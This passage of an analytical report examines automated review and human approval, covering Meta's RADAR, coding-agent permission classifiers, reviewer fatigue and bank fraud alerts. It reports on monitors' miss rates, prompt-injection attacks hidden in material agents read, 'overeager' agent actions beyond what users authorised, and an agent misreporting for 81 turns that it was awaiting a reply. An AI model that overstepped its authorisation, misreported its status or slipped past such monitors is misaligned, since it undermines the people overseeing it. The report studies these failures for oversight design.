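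Meta also concludes that loosening the threshold did not reduce safety. But the ratios it cites are the same totals for all 535,290 changes, which combine those from before and after the decision. Testing the conclusion requires the incident rate for only the changes that the new threshold let in, those ranked between the 25th and 50th percentiles. Even if these were five times as risky as the changes the old threshold allowed, the overall average could easily still be low.

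Experts at Meta compared RADAR with human reviewers more directly by examining every incident caused by a change that RADAR had reviewed. They judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This evidence is useful, but it relies on people's guesses about what a colleague would have noticed. It also covers only faults serious enough to be declared incidents, which excludes problems such as a slightly slower page or a confusing label.

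Meta can also catch a serious fault after a change lands, before it becomes an incident. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes health checks that every change must pass as it spreads across the company's machines. The software compares machines running the new code with machines running the old code. If the machines running the new code crash more often or return more errors, most systems automatically go back to the previous version. A change that RADAR should have stopped may therefore do no damage, which makes RADAR's mistakes harder to count. As with any staged release, the checks can still miss a fault such as a wrong sales tax calculation.

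RADAR may still be adequate for Meta's purposes if the changes it approves seldom cause known incidents. Judging that requires the number of incidents per 100,000 changes, but Meta gives only the ratio of that rate to the rate for other changes.

### How much faster changes land

Meta reports that the median time from publishing a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower for changes that RADAR reviewed. A duration can't fall by more than 100%. Houck interprets the figure as 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%. If Meta instead meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, the reduction is about 77%.

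The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was only 35% lower. Both comparisons have the same selection problem as the incident rate, because simple changes would also have moved through human review faster. The saving for reviewers is more certain, since nobody has to read a change that RADAR lands. Houck warns that without review, engineers also learn less about one another's code. Meta's engineers consider this loss acceptable for now because the exempted changes are so different from those people usually discuss, but they expect the tradeoff to change as RADAR covers more.

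### Similar systems at smaller companies

Several smaller companies have published results from their own systems, and those from Vercel, a web-hosting company, offer a fairer comparison than Meta's. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that labels each pull request as low-risk or high-risk. Low-risk ones can merge without human review. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that merged this way, and two of the 513 that people reviewed.

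Both groups had the same label, so comparing them removes much of the selection problem. Some remains, because people chose which low-risk pull requests to review and may have chosen the ones they were less sure about. There were also too few reverts to show a difference between the groups. If two reverts occurred at random among the 1,184 pull requests, both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Still, zero reverts among the 671 unreviewed pull requests makes a revert rate above about 0.5% unlikely for that group.

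Vercel's results also show how such a classifier may miss risky changes. Vercel's classifier rated 8% of security changes and 7% of changes affecting data integrity as low-risk. Some of these may have been harmless, and a separate rule sends changes to protected files to a person regardless of the label. But the model rates a change as low-risk whenever it finds no evidence of danger in the code, so it may miss dangers caused by missing code, such as when an agent forgets to check whether a user may see an invoice.

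The freed time seems to have helped with the riskier changes. Pull requests per reviewer fell from 13 a week to just over five, and reviewers raised a security concern on 27.2% of high-risk ones, up from 6.3%. The new label may have prompted some of these comments. Hasty approvals of high-risk changes fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%, and the only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had flagged and a person had approved.

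A similar shift may have occurred at the software company Assembled. Wang (2026) reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that after Assembled's engineers adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16. The company then let software approve low-risk changes. Merged pull requests rose to 2.4 times their level before the agents, and large ones rose 3.5-fold, even though the software generally did not approve those. Perhaps reviewers used the time they saved on small changes to read the large ones. But the agents were also producing more code throughout, so it is unclear how much the automatic approvals contributed.

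At Rewind, a company that backs up other firms' data, a system approves about 40% of pull requests. Many of these are one-line updates to the version number of an internal library. North reports that Rewind first ran the system for a week without letting it decide anything, and that people who reviewed the same changes agreed with about 99% of its approvals. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system had posted its verdict where reviewers could see it and people approve most routine changes anyway. At Vercel, reviewers requested changes on only 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, so a program that approved all of them without reading any would match their decisions nearly as often.

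At Rewind, a person must merge every change that an agent wrote, even if the system has approved it, and is then responsible for it. Meta has dropped this safeguard for changes from some sources. Rewind also searches its incident reports for changes that the system approved, and had found none after the first two weeks.

*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service company Intercom, reports that more than 19% of the company's pull requests merge without a human reviewer. Engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare changes by who wrote them, not by who reviewed them. The comparison also has the same weakness as Meta's ratio, because engineers may give agents the simpler tasks.

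### What an audit sample or a randomised holdout would add

The most serious mistake a system like RADAR can make is to rate a dangerous change as safe. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests adding a stage that checks "safe" ratings. If people had to check every one, automatic approval would not reduce their work, but they could audit a sample to estimate how often the mistake occurs.

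Meta has already done something similar for the alarms from its health checks. KL and colleagues report that a year of improvements cut the rate of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers tested that figure by examining 500 randomly chosen alarms and found it nearly right. They could also examine 500 changes that RADAR had landed, ideally mixed in with ordinary changes so that they wouldn't know which ones RADAR had approved.

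If they found no harmful change, the harmful share would probably be below 0.6%, by the rule of three from the first section. At that limit, almost 2,000 of the 331,720 changes could still be harmful. Checking 3,000 with the same result would lower the limit to 0.1%, or about 330 changes, and take about 500 hours at ten minutes each. Meta can spare that time, because RADAR may save several times as many hours on a single busy day.

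An audit doesn't show whether human review would have prevented the damage. To find out, Meta would need a *randomised holdout*, in which it randomly picks some of the changes RADAR is about to land and sends them to human reviewers instead. Because the choice is random, the reviewed and unreviewed changes should be equally risky at the start, so a later difference in reverts or incidents would show the effect of human review.

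Meta could run such an experiment, since Paraspatki and colleagues have already randomly divided 15,794 of the company's riskiest changes into two groups. In one, they assigned an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to land a change without the recommended approval. In that group, reviewers wrote about 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more of the changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up with a risk score below the threshold, while the time to land rose by only 0.45%. The trial measured review activity and risk scores but not incidents. A lower score may mean that the code became safer, or only that authors learned how to lower it.

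The necessary size of a holdout depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose engineers revert 1% of the changes that RADAR lands. If Meta had sent a random 10% of the 331,720 changes (about 33,000) to people, and human review had lowered the revert rate to 0.8%, the experiment would almost certainly have detected the difference. The reviews would have taken about 5,500 hours.

A difference in incidents is much harder to detect. If 1 in 10,000 of these changes causes an incident, then even with half the changes held out for human review, there might be 17 incidents among the unreviewed changes and 8 among the reviewed ones, a gap that could still be due to chance. Those reviews would take more than 27,000 hours. A holdout is therefore better suited to counting the faults that human reviewers stop before landing and the changes that engineers later revert. Even at Meta's scale, it would remain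 uncertain whether exempting low-risk changes from human review leads to more of the rarest and worst failures.

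## Approval requests in coding agents

RADAR assesses finished changes, which have no effect until they land. A coding agent also runs commands, installs software and contacts servers while it works. If it deletes a database, the data is gone before anyone opens a pull request. The harness therefore has to determine before each action whether to ask a person for approval, usually the developer who started the agent.

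### How the harness stops an action

A language model can't run anything by itself. It writes a *tool call*, a request that names a tool and what the tool should do. The harness carries out each call, so it can also hold one back.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the company's coding agent in which software answers most of the approval requests that used to go to the user. The software first applies fixed rules. These immediately allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file or searching text, and most actions that the user has chosen to always allow. They also allow edits to files inside the project, because the user can restore earlier versions through version control.

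Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second language model that compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block. These rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or changing shared systems. The classifier then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user asked for the action. It outputs yes or no, whereas RADAR uses a score and a threshold. The harness runs an approved action and returns a refused one to the agent with a reason. A harness can also pause and ask the user, as Claude Code did by default before auto mode.

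OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on limiting where it can act. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the operating system confines the agent to a *sandbox*, typically the current project, with network access turned off. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and must request approval for anything outside it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The second option reduces interruptions, but it also covers later actions the user hasn't seen.

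Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an approval step only works if the decision controls whether the action can run. A system that records a refusal but still lets the action run does not meet this condition.

### A session with a file edit, an installation and a deployment

Suppose the owner of the online shop tells an agent to make sales tax depend on the delivery address. The agent first edits the tax function. The file is inside the project, so the harness applies the edit without requesting approval. A reviewer will see the change in the pull request, and one command restores the old version if the edit is wrong.

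Next, the agent wants to install a library that interprets postal addresses. If the project already lists the library among the packages it needs, an exception in Claude Code's rules allows the installation. Otherwise, the classifier judges it. A developer can remove a package in seconds, but that doesn't undo the effects of any code the package ran during installation. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that agents routinely request packages that don't exist, and that attackers register those names in advance.

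Finally, the tests pass, and the agent's next step is to deploy the new version to the live shop. Claude Code's default rules block deployments to live systems, and an instruction to fix the tax calculation doesn't clearly authorise one, so the owner should decide.

| Action | Easy to undo | Hard to undo | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the tax function | The edit | Nothing, until the code runs somewhere | Run |
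| Install a listed package | The installation | Little, if the package is already in use | Run |
| Install a new package | The installation | Anything its code sent or changed | Check, and ask if in doubt |
| Deploy to the live shop | The software version | Wrong charges, invoices sent to customers | Ask |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the harness requested approval only for those calls, a person would get about 8 requests per 1,000 calls. A language model judged each call separately, so the estimate can't account for calls that are harmless individually but do damage in combination.

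Being able to undo an action is also of limited help. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the restored agents would probably have made the same mistake. Most of these agents were answering research questions, so the proportions may differ for coding.

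### What the person sees, and what the agent does meanwhile

An approval request that shows only the name of a deployment script gives the owner little to judge. She needs to know which system the script will change, which edits it includes, whether the tests passed, and how to restore the previous version. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action by what it would do rather than by how the command is worded, so when an agent tries to run a script it has written, the classifier examines the script. People need the same information, and Jarmak warns that reviewers can seem ineffective when the interface didn't show them the evidence.

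The agent's own explanation needs more caution. Anthropic withholds it from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. In the company's tests, the classifier did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands. A person may need the explanation to understand the request, but it seems wise to show it separately from facts the harness has collected itself.

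The simplest harness stops the agent until the person answers. This is safe, but if the developer is at lunch for an hour, the agent may do nothing for that hour. A harness could instead let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as writing more tests. The approval must then apply only to the version the person saw. If the agent changes the tax function while the deployment request is pending, the harness has to deploy the old copy or ask again. It also needs a rule for when nobody answers, such as refusing the request after 600 seconds, as in Besanson's purchasing example.

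The agent also needs confirmation that its question has reached someone. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker where some code was located. It sent the question to the wrong person and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A harness that itself delivers the question and checks for an answer would prevent this.

### How carefully people answer

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's description of the classifier, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

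A careful reviewer could still approve 97% of requests. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To find out whether reviewers notice harmful actions, someone has to show them actions already known to be harmful.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the two cases of disagreement, and the other numbers in the table were calculated by subtraction.

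| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A person and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they should have caught about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

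Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, so the later rate may be barely better than refusing at random. Session length may not explain the whole drop, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

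The testers had no project of their own to protect, and developers probably look harder at commands that could destroy their work. Even so, developers would have to do many times better than the testers to match the classifier on these commands. Anthropic also ran the study in support of its own product.

### A model of reviewers who tire

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. The chance r that the reviewer stops a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

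r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of requests they can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of stopping a dangerous action falls to 60% after 45 requests, and from 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or a block. At a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions (about 47) got through when the system escalated all 125 actions, and 42% (about 35) got through when it escalated 64% of them. Escalating fewer actions let some dangerous ones run without review, but the reviewer was fresher and caught more dangerous actions overall.

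At the best escalation rate, the reviewer still received 80 requests, over three times their capacity. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, so escalating a dangerous action is always better than letting it run. The damage comes from earlier requests that tire the reviewer, especially the harmless ones. A system can therefore safely make fewer requests if it is better at separating dangerous actions from harmless ones. Turan's set was deliberately difficult, and two thirds of the actions were dangerous. In real sessions nearly all actions are harmless, so a system with a good filter could make far fewer requests.

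Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The labels in the 125-action set were one person's judgments. The three reviewers who disagreed about which actions were risky were language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and agreement among human reviewers may differ.

Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, tested real people. It supports the idea that reviewers get worse, but contradicts the assumption that they start out perfect. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17% of dangerous commands, asking less often can raise the catch rate from 5% to 17% at best. A larger improvement would require asking about different things or showing reviewers more. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage when they have something substantial to judge, although they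 may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

### The classifier's false alarms and misses

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its employees, real *overeager* actions (in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted), and artificial attempts to leak data.

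| Measure | Actions tested | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, real actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release actions that the first stage flagged, but it can't flag new ones. It removes about 95% of the false alarms and releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from real mistakes, but it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

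In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The sales tax example had the same difficulty, because nobody had written down what the owner wanted. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

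False alarms take up much less of people's time here than in the systems described so far. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions and 100 are harmful. At the measured rates, the classifier blocks 83 of those and about 400 harmless ones. Reviewing the 400 at ten minutes each would take a person about 67 hours. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task, so nobody has to review it. The classifier can therefore be stricter than it could be if people had to check every action it blocked.

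Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after the classifier refuses three actions in a row or twenty in one session. If no user is present, it stops the run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 actions, and three unrelated ones in a row would almost never happen. Repeated refusals therefore usually mean that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or that the classifier is wrongly blocking actions that are normal for the project. A person should review either case. But the rule doesn't catch the 17 harmful actions that the classifier approved, because Claude Code doesn't ask anyone about approved actions.

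Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without prompts, but arguably a step back for those who read every request carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment suggests that few users read every request carefully, at least after the first fifty prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and a language model graded the harm. The overall rates of harm also depend on how often the system flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, harm would be slightly more common in auto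 mode overall, at 0.072% of sessions against 0.063%. The results are consistent with auto mode being safer but can't establish that it is.

Removing the prompts may also increase the amount of code that people have to review. Among business customers who had adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests. These users may have been more productive to begin with, but if auto mode caused even part of the increase, developers save time on prompts while their colleagues have more code to review.

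### Comparable figures from OpenAI

OpenAI has similarly replaced the user with a reviewing agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that examines every request to leave the sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals. After the other three it stopped and asked the user, who therefore got three requests instead of 720.

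The sandbox allowed most actions without a request for approval, and it did so without assessing their risk. If OpenAI had allowed its agents to do less inside the sandbox, they would have made more requests and the reviewing agent would have looked more useful.

In tests, the reviewing agent approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% if all those approvals were right. Over all actions, including those inside the sandbox, the rate is about 0.07%. As at Rewind, agreement with people who approve almost everything is weak evidence. The tests with dangerous actions are more informative. The reviewing agent missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions, compared with 17% in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic used actions from real sessions, and artificial ones may be easier to recognise. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewing agent provides no guarantees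 and never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run a direct comparison, which hid malicious instructions in material that the agents had to read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with the reviewing agent. Without these safeguards, the rates were 0.09% and 19.03%. The reviewing agent thus stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked on Codex, while almost none would have worked on Claude even without its classifier. Most of the gap between the products comes from how well the models themselves resist such instructions. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since changed its reviewing agent.

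### From approving steps to interrupting

Users had begun to give up step-by-step approval before auto mode existed. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

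Anthropic concludes that experienced users now supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who approve every step also have less reason to interrupt, since they can refuse a step instead.

Interrupting can stop mistakes that take time, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program, but not a single command that deletes a database in a second. It also requires someone to be watching, which is easy for the median turn of 45 seconds but unlikely for the longest turns, which last more than 45 minutes. People interrupted most often to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), rather than because of danger. Anthropic counted the interruptions but not the harmful actions they prevented.

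Based on this evidence, Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require human approval for every action, because such rules would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later experiment supports this advice about approvals. The case for replacing approvals with interruption is weaker, at least for irreversible actions, because the interruption comes too late.

### Agents that ask for help

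An agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In 35% of cases it asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. This doesn't require a classifier, but the agent has to detect that it might be wrong.

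Agents often don't notice errors. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents' accuracy has improved more than their reliability. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, which summarizes that research, reports that of the abilities measured, agents were weakest at knowing when they were wrong, and that the confidence they report often carries little information.

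Suppose two agents each process 1,000 cases and get 275 wrong. People review the 200 cases in which each agent is least confident and correct every error they contain. If the first agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, its 200 cases will contain about 55 errors, and about 78% of all its cases end up correct. If half of the second agent's 200 cases are wrong, people correct 100 errors, and 82.5% of all its cases end up correct. The same amount of review therefore corrects almost twice as many of the second agent's errors.

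In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference with a method developed at Scale AI, an AI company. They gave 16 systems questions about patients' medical records, 750 cases in all. In one case, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level. The method keeps the agent's answer when its confidence is high enough and sends the other cases to a clinician. It looks for the cheapest rule that reaches a required reliability, then tests that rule on cases not used to choose it.

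On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability with human reviewers, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. An organisation with 1,000 cases a day would therefore have to review 96 more with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5, even though GPT-5.4 is slightly more accurate. Xue, Chatrath and Zhu report in *Introducing READY* that accuracy and the ability to pick out the right cases for review were almost unrelated across all 16 systems (correlation −0.12). Qwen-3.7-Plus, one of the least accurate systems, gave the best indication of which cases needed human review.

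Both review shares seem high for such a modest target. Chatrath and colleagues simulated the human reviewers and assumed that they get 90% of their cases right. At that rate, sending a random fifth of GPT-5.4's cases to people would on average raise reliability to about 76%. The extra review is most likely needed because a rule passes only if the test cases show with statistical confidence that it meets the target, so its expected reliability has to be well above 76%.

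The reviewers' assumed accuracy also limits the accuracy of the whole system. If people are right 90% of the time, no rule based on a less accurate agent can be expected to exceed 90%. Once the target reached about 85%, every system in the comparison needed people to review every case. A clinician who studies one patient's record will do better than a developer clicking through prompts, but 90% is still an assumption. The method also lets the agent send people as many cases as the target requires, whereas a bank with a fixed team of analysts has to choose which cases to leave unreviewed.

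If an agent asks for approval only when it is unsure, people never see the cases where it is confident and wrong. At the error rates in this comparison, even a small audit sample would include some of them.

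## Bank alerts for fraud and money laundering

Banks were using software to screen transactions and send only the alerts to people long before anyone used coding agents. U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, began doing this in 2004. Like other banks, it had a fixed team of analysts and a growing number of transactions. The events there, and later at TD Bank, are unusually well documented because both banks faced criminal cases and had to agree to a detailed account of the facts.

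### From a transaction to a report

Suppose a restaurant usually deposits about $3,000 in cash a week. One week it deposits $9,000 on each of four days and then wires the money abroad. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 a day to the government, so a series of deposits just below that amount is a warning sign.

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on TD Bank describes how a bank finds suspicious transactions. Software checks transactions against rules, which banks call scenarios, and creates an alert when they match one. A scenario might be three cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within a week. An analyst reviews the alert and closes it if she finds an innocent explanation, such as a restaurant having catered a festival. Otherwise, she passes the case on for further investigation, or the bank files a *suspicious activity report* with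 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

Some software also computes a risk score. U.S. Bank's software scored every transaction once a month by how unusual it was for that customer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on the bank. Such a score can detect a change in behaviour that no rule covers. It is less useful against a business that has laundered money since it opened its account, because laundering is then normal for that customer.

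With monthly scoring, the money has usually moved before an analyst sees the alert. Her review therefore mainly produces information for investigators, whereas code review can stop a change before it is merged. The legal standard for reporting is correspondingly low. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime.

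### Why misses are easier to count in fraud

When a thief empties an account, the owner notices and complains. The bank then knows that its software or its analyst missed a fraud, and it can use the case to measure the detection rate and improve the model. Most of the frauds that get through are discovered, but when a bank turns down a payment or an application, it may never learn whether the request was honest.

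Fraud often comes to light too late to recover the money. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign authorities to freeze stolen funds. Victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million to the programme in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The foreign authorities froze about half of this, and $95.5 million, or 26%, went back to the victims.

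In money laundering, everyone involved wants the transaction to go through, so nobody complains. If the software misses the laundering, the bank may never find out. Even a reported case may remain uncertain, because the report records only a suspicion and a conviction may come years later or not at all. In practice, banks count an alert as correct if it led to a report. A model trained on these decisions learns to reproduce the investigators' judgments, so it will also learn to dismiss schemes they don't recognise.

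### Millions of reports, and no count of alerts

In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, the latter up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also cites FinCEN, gives 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for calendar year 2025, with 2.2 million of them from banks, savings associations and credit unions. The two periods start only three months apart, so the figures probably also differ in what they count.

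A report escalates a case to the authorities, whose capacity for review is also limited. Reading 4.8 million reports at ten minutes each would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 people working for a year. The authorities mostly search the reports instead, and ran 63.9 million searches in the year. Of the cases that Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators opened, 88.6% had a suspicious activity report, a cash report or a similar filing on the main subject, but only 11.7% had begun with one. The filings therefore seem to help mostly when investigators already have a name. A report that nobody has used yet may still become useful, so it is hard to say how many of the 4.8 million were false alarms.

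It is hard to say what share of alerts are false. FinCEN's review counts reports but not the alerts that analysts closed, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. People in the industry often say that 90% or more of alerts are false, and the U.S. Bank case provides a similar figure with a clear source. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the bank rechecked six months of transactions with better monitoring, which produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports. If each report came from one alert, about 91% of the alerts did not lead to a report.

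That figure covers only alerts the bank had previously suppressed, and the alerts it did review may have been right more often. It is also the share of alerts that were false, which can be high even when the false-alarm rate is low, as in the base-rate example.

### U.S. Bank: alerts limited to what the staff could handle

In 2012, U.S. Bank had over $340 billion in assets and 32 people to investigate alerts. On the vendor's advice, the bank had set its scoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of every alert above a given score. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing.

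The bank explained internally that investigators should spend their time on alerts from its 22 rules, which were more likely to reveal suspicious activity. This is sensible for a team of fixed size, but the bank also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most, and it investigated very few of the alerts on wire transfers. In June 2013, the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, though it may have counted some twice, and investigators looked at fewer than 100.

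Another rule suppressed alerts on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days. This avoids investigating the same deposits twice, but a launderer's further deposits raise no new alert for three months. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the rule applied even if the earlier alert had led to a report. A limited review of three of the bank's rules found that it had suppressed about 6,900 alerts that would have been productive.

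The bank knew that its limits caused it to miss suspicious transactions, because it tested them. In *below-threshold testing*, investigators review a sample of the transactions that came closest to causing an alert. If many of these are suspicious, the threshold is too high. By October 2009, the bank had tested 47 such items, and 17 had led to a report. The bank's head of anti-money-laundering work gave this as 26% in a memo to his superior, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. Because the sample was small, the true share could have been anywhere from about 24% to 50%, but any share in that range would have justified lowering the threshold.

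Later tests found even more suspicious transactions. In November 2011, an employee said that 30% to 80% of the items tested over the previous year had led to a report, depending on the rule. Because suspicious transactions were so common just below the threshold, this kind of audit needs far fewer cases than the random samples in the first section.

Staff asked for more investigators. In the 2009 memo, they projected 47% more reports than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff, and described the team as stretched "dangerously thin". Several months after a second memo in 2010, the bank hired two people. In April 2012 it stopped the tests. According to the minutes, it did so because most of the customers found this way would eventually cross the threshold anyway. Fewer than half had done so in the small sample behind this claim, and the U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the bank stopped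 mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to investigate.

The tests found reportable activity in 30% to 80% of cases, but the later review of six months found it in only about 9% of alerts. These results are compatible because the tests covered the cases nearest the threshold on four of the rules, while the review went much further below it and also corrected other gaps in the monitoring. If a score has any predictive value, a bank that keeps lowering its threshold will find less and less reportable activity for each additional hour of work.

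A bank has to stop investigating alerts at some point, and prosecutors objected to how U.S. Bank chose that point. Suppose investigating an alert costs $200 and a justified report is worth $4,000 to society. Alerts are then worth investigating as long as more than 5% of them lead to a justified report. A bank using this rule would set its threshold where the yield falls to 5%, count the alerts above it, and hire enough people to investigate them. U.S. Bank started with the number of people it had and accepted whatever yield resulted. As its transactions grew and its team didn't, the level of suspicion needed for an investigation rose without anyone deciding to raise it.

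A bank can't calculate this threshold exactly because nobody knows the value of a report. But U.S. Bank could see without an exact figure that it was investigating too few alerts. If alerts with a 9% yield were worth investigating in the later review, those with a yield of 30% or more had been worth investigating in 2011.

It is also impossible to tell from a threshold alone how the bank chose it. In 2012, a new officer ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts. The bank then set a fixed score as the threshold, but it picked one that would produce about 500 alerts a month, as before. The new method was still a small improvement, because the number of alerts could now rise if suspicious transactions became more common, instead of staying at 500.

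If each of the 24,179 additional alerts had taken two hours, investigating them within six months would have required about 48 more people, costing $4.8 million a year at $100,000 each. The bank paid $528 million to settle the criminal case and a related penalty from its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and another $70 million to FinCEN. The total would have employed those people for over a century. The saving had looked attractive because other people bore the harm from the missed cases, as in the model by Catalini and colleagues. The penalties came years later, and the bank had tried to avoid them by hiding the limits from the OCC. The OCC had repeatedly warned it against setting its level of monitoring by the number of staff.

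More alerts wouldn't have prevented every miss, because the bank was slow to report at least one customer whom an investigator had already identified as suspicious. That customer, Scott Tucker, ran an illegal lending business and moved most of its revenue of more than $2 billion through the bank. In 2011, after press reports about him, an investigator examined his accounts and told supervisors that he hid behind shell companies. The bank closed some of the accounts but filed no report until it received a subpoena two years later. Meanwhile, another $176 million from the business flowed into his remaining and new accounts.

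### TD Bank: most transactions never screened

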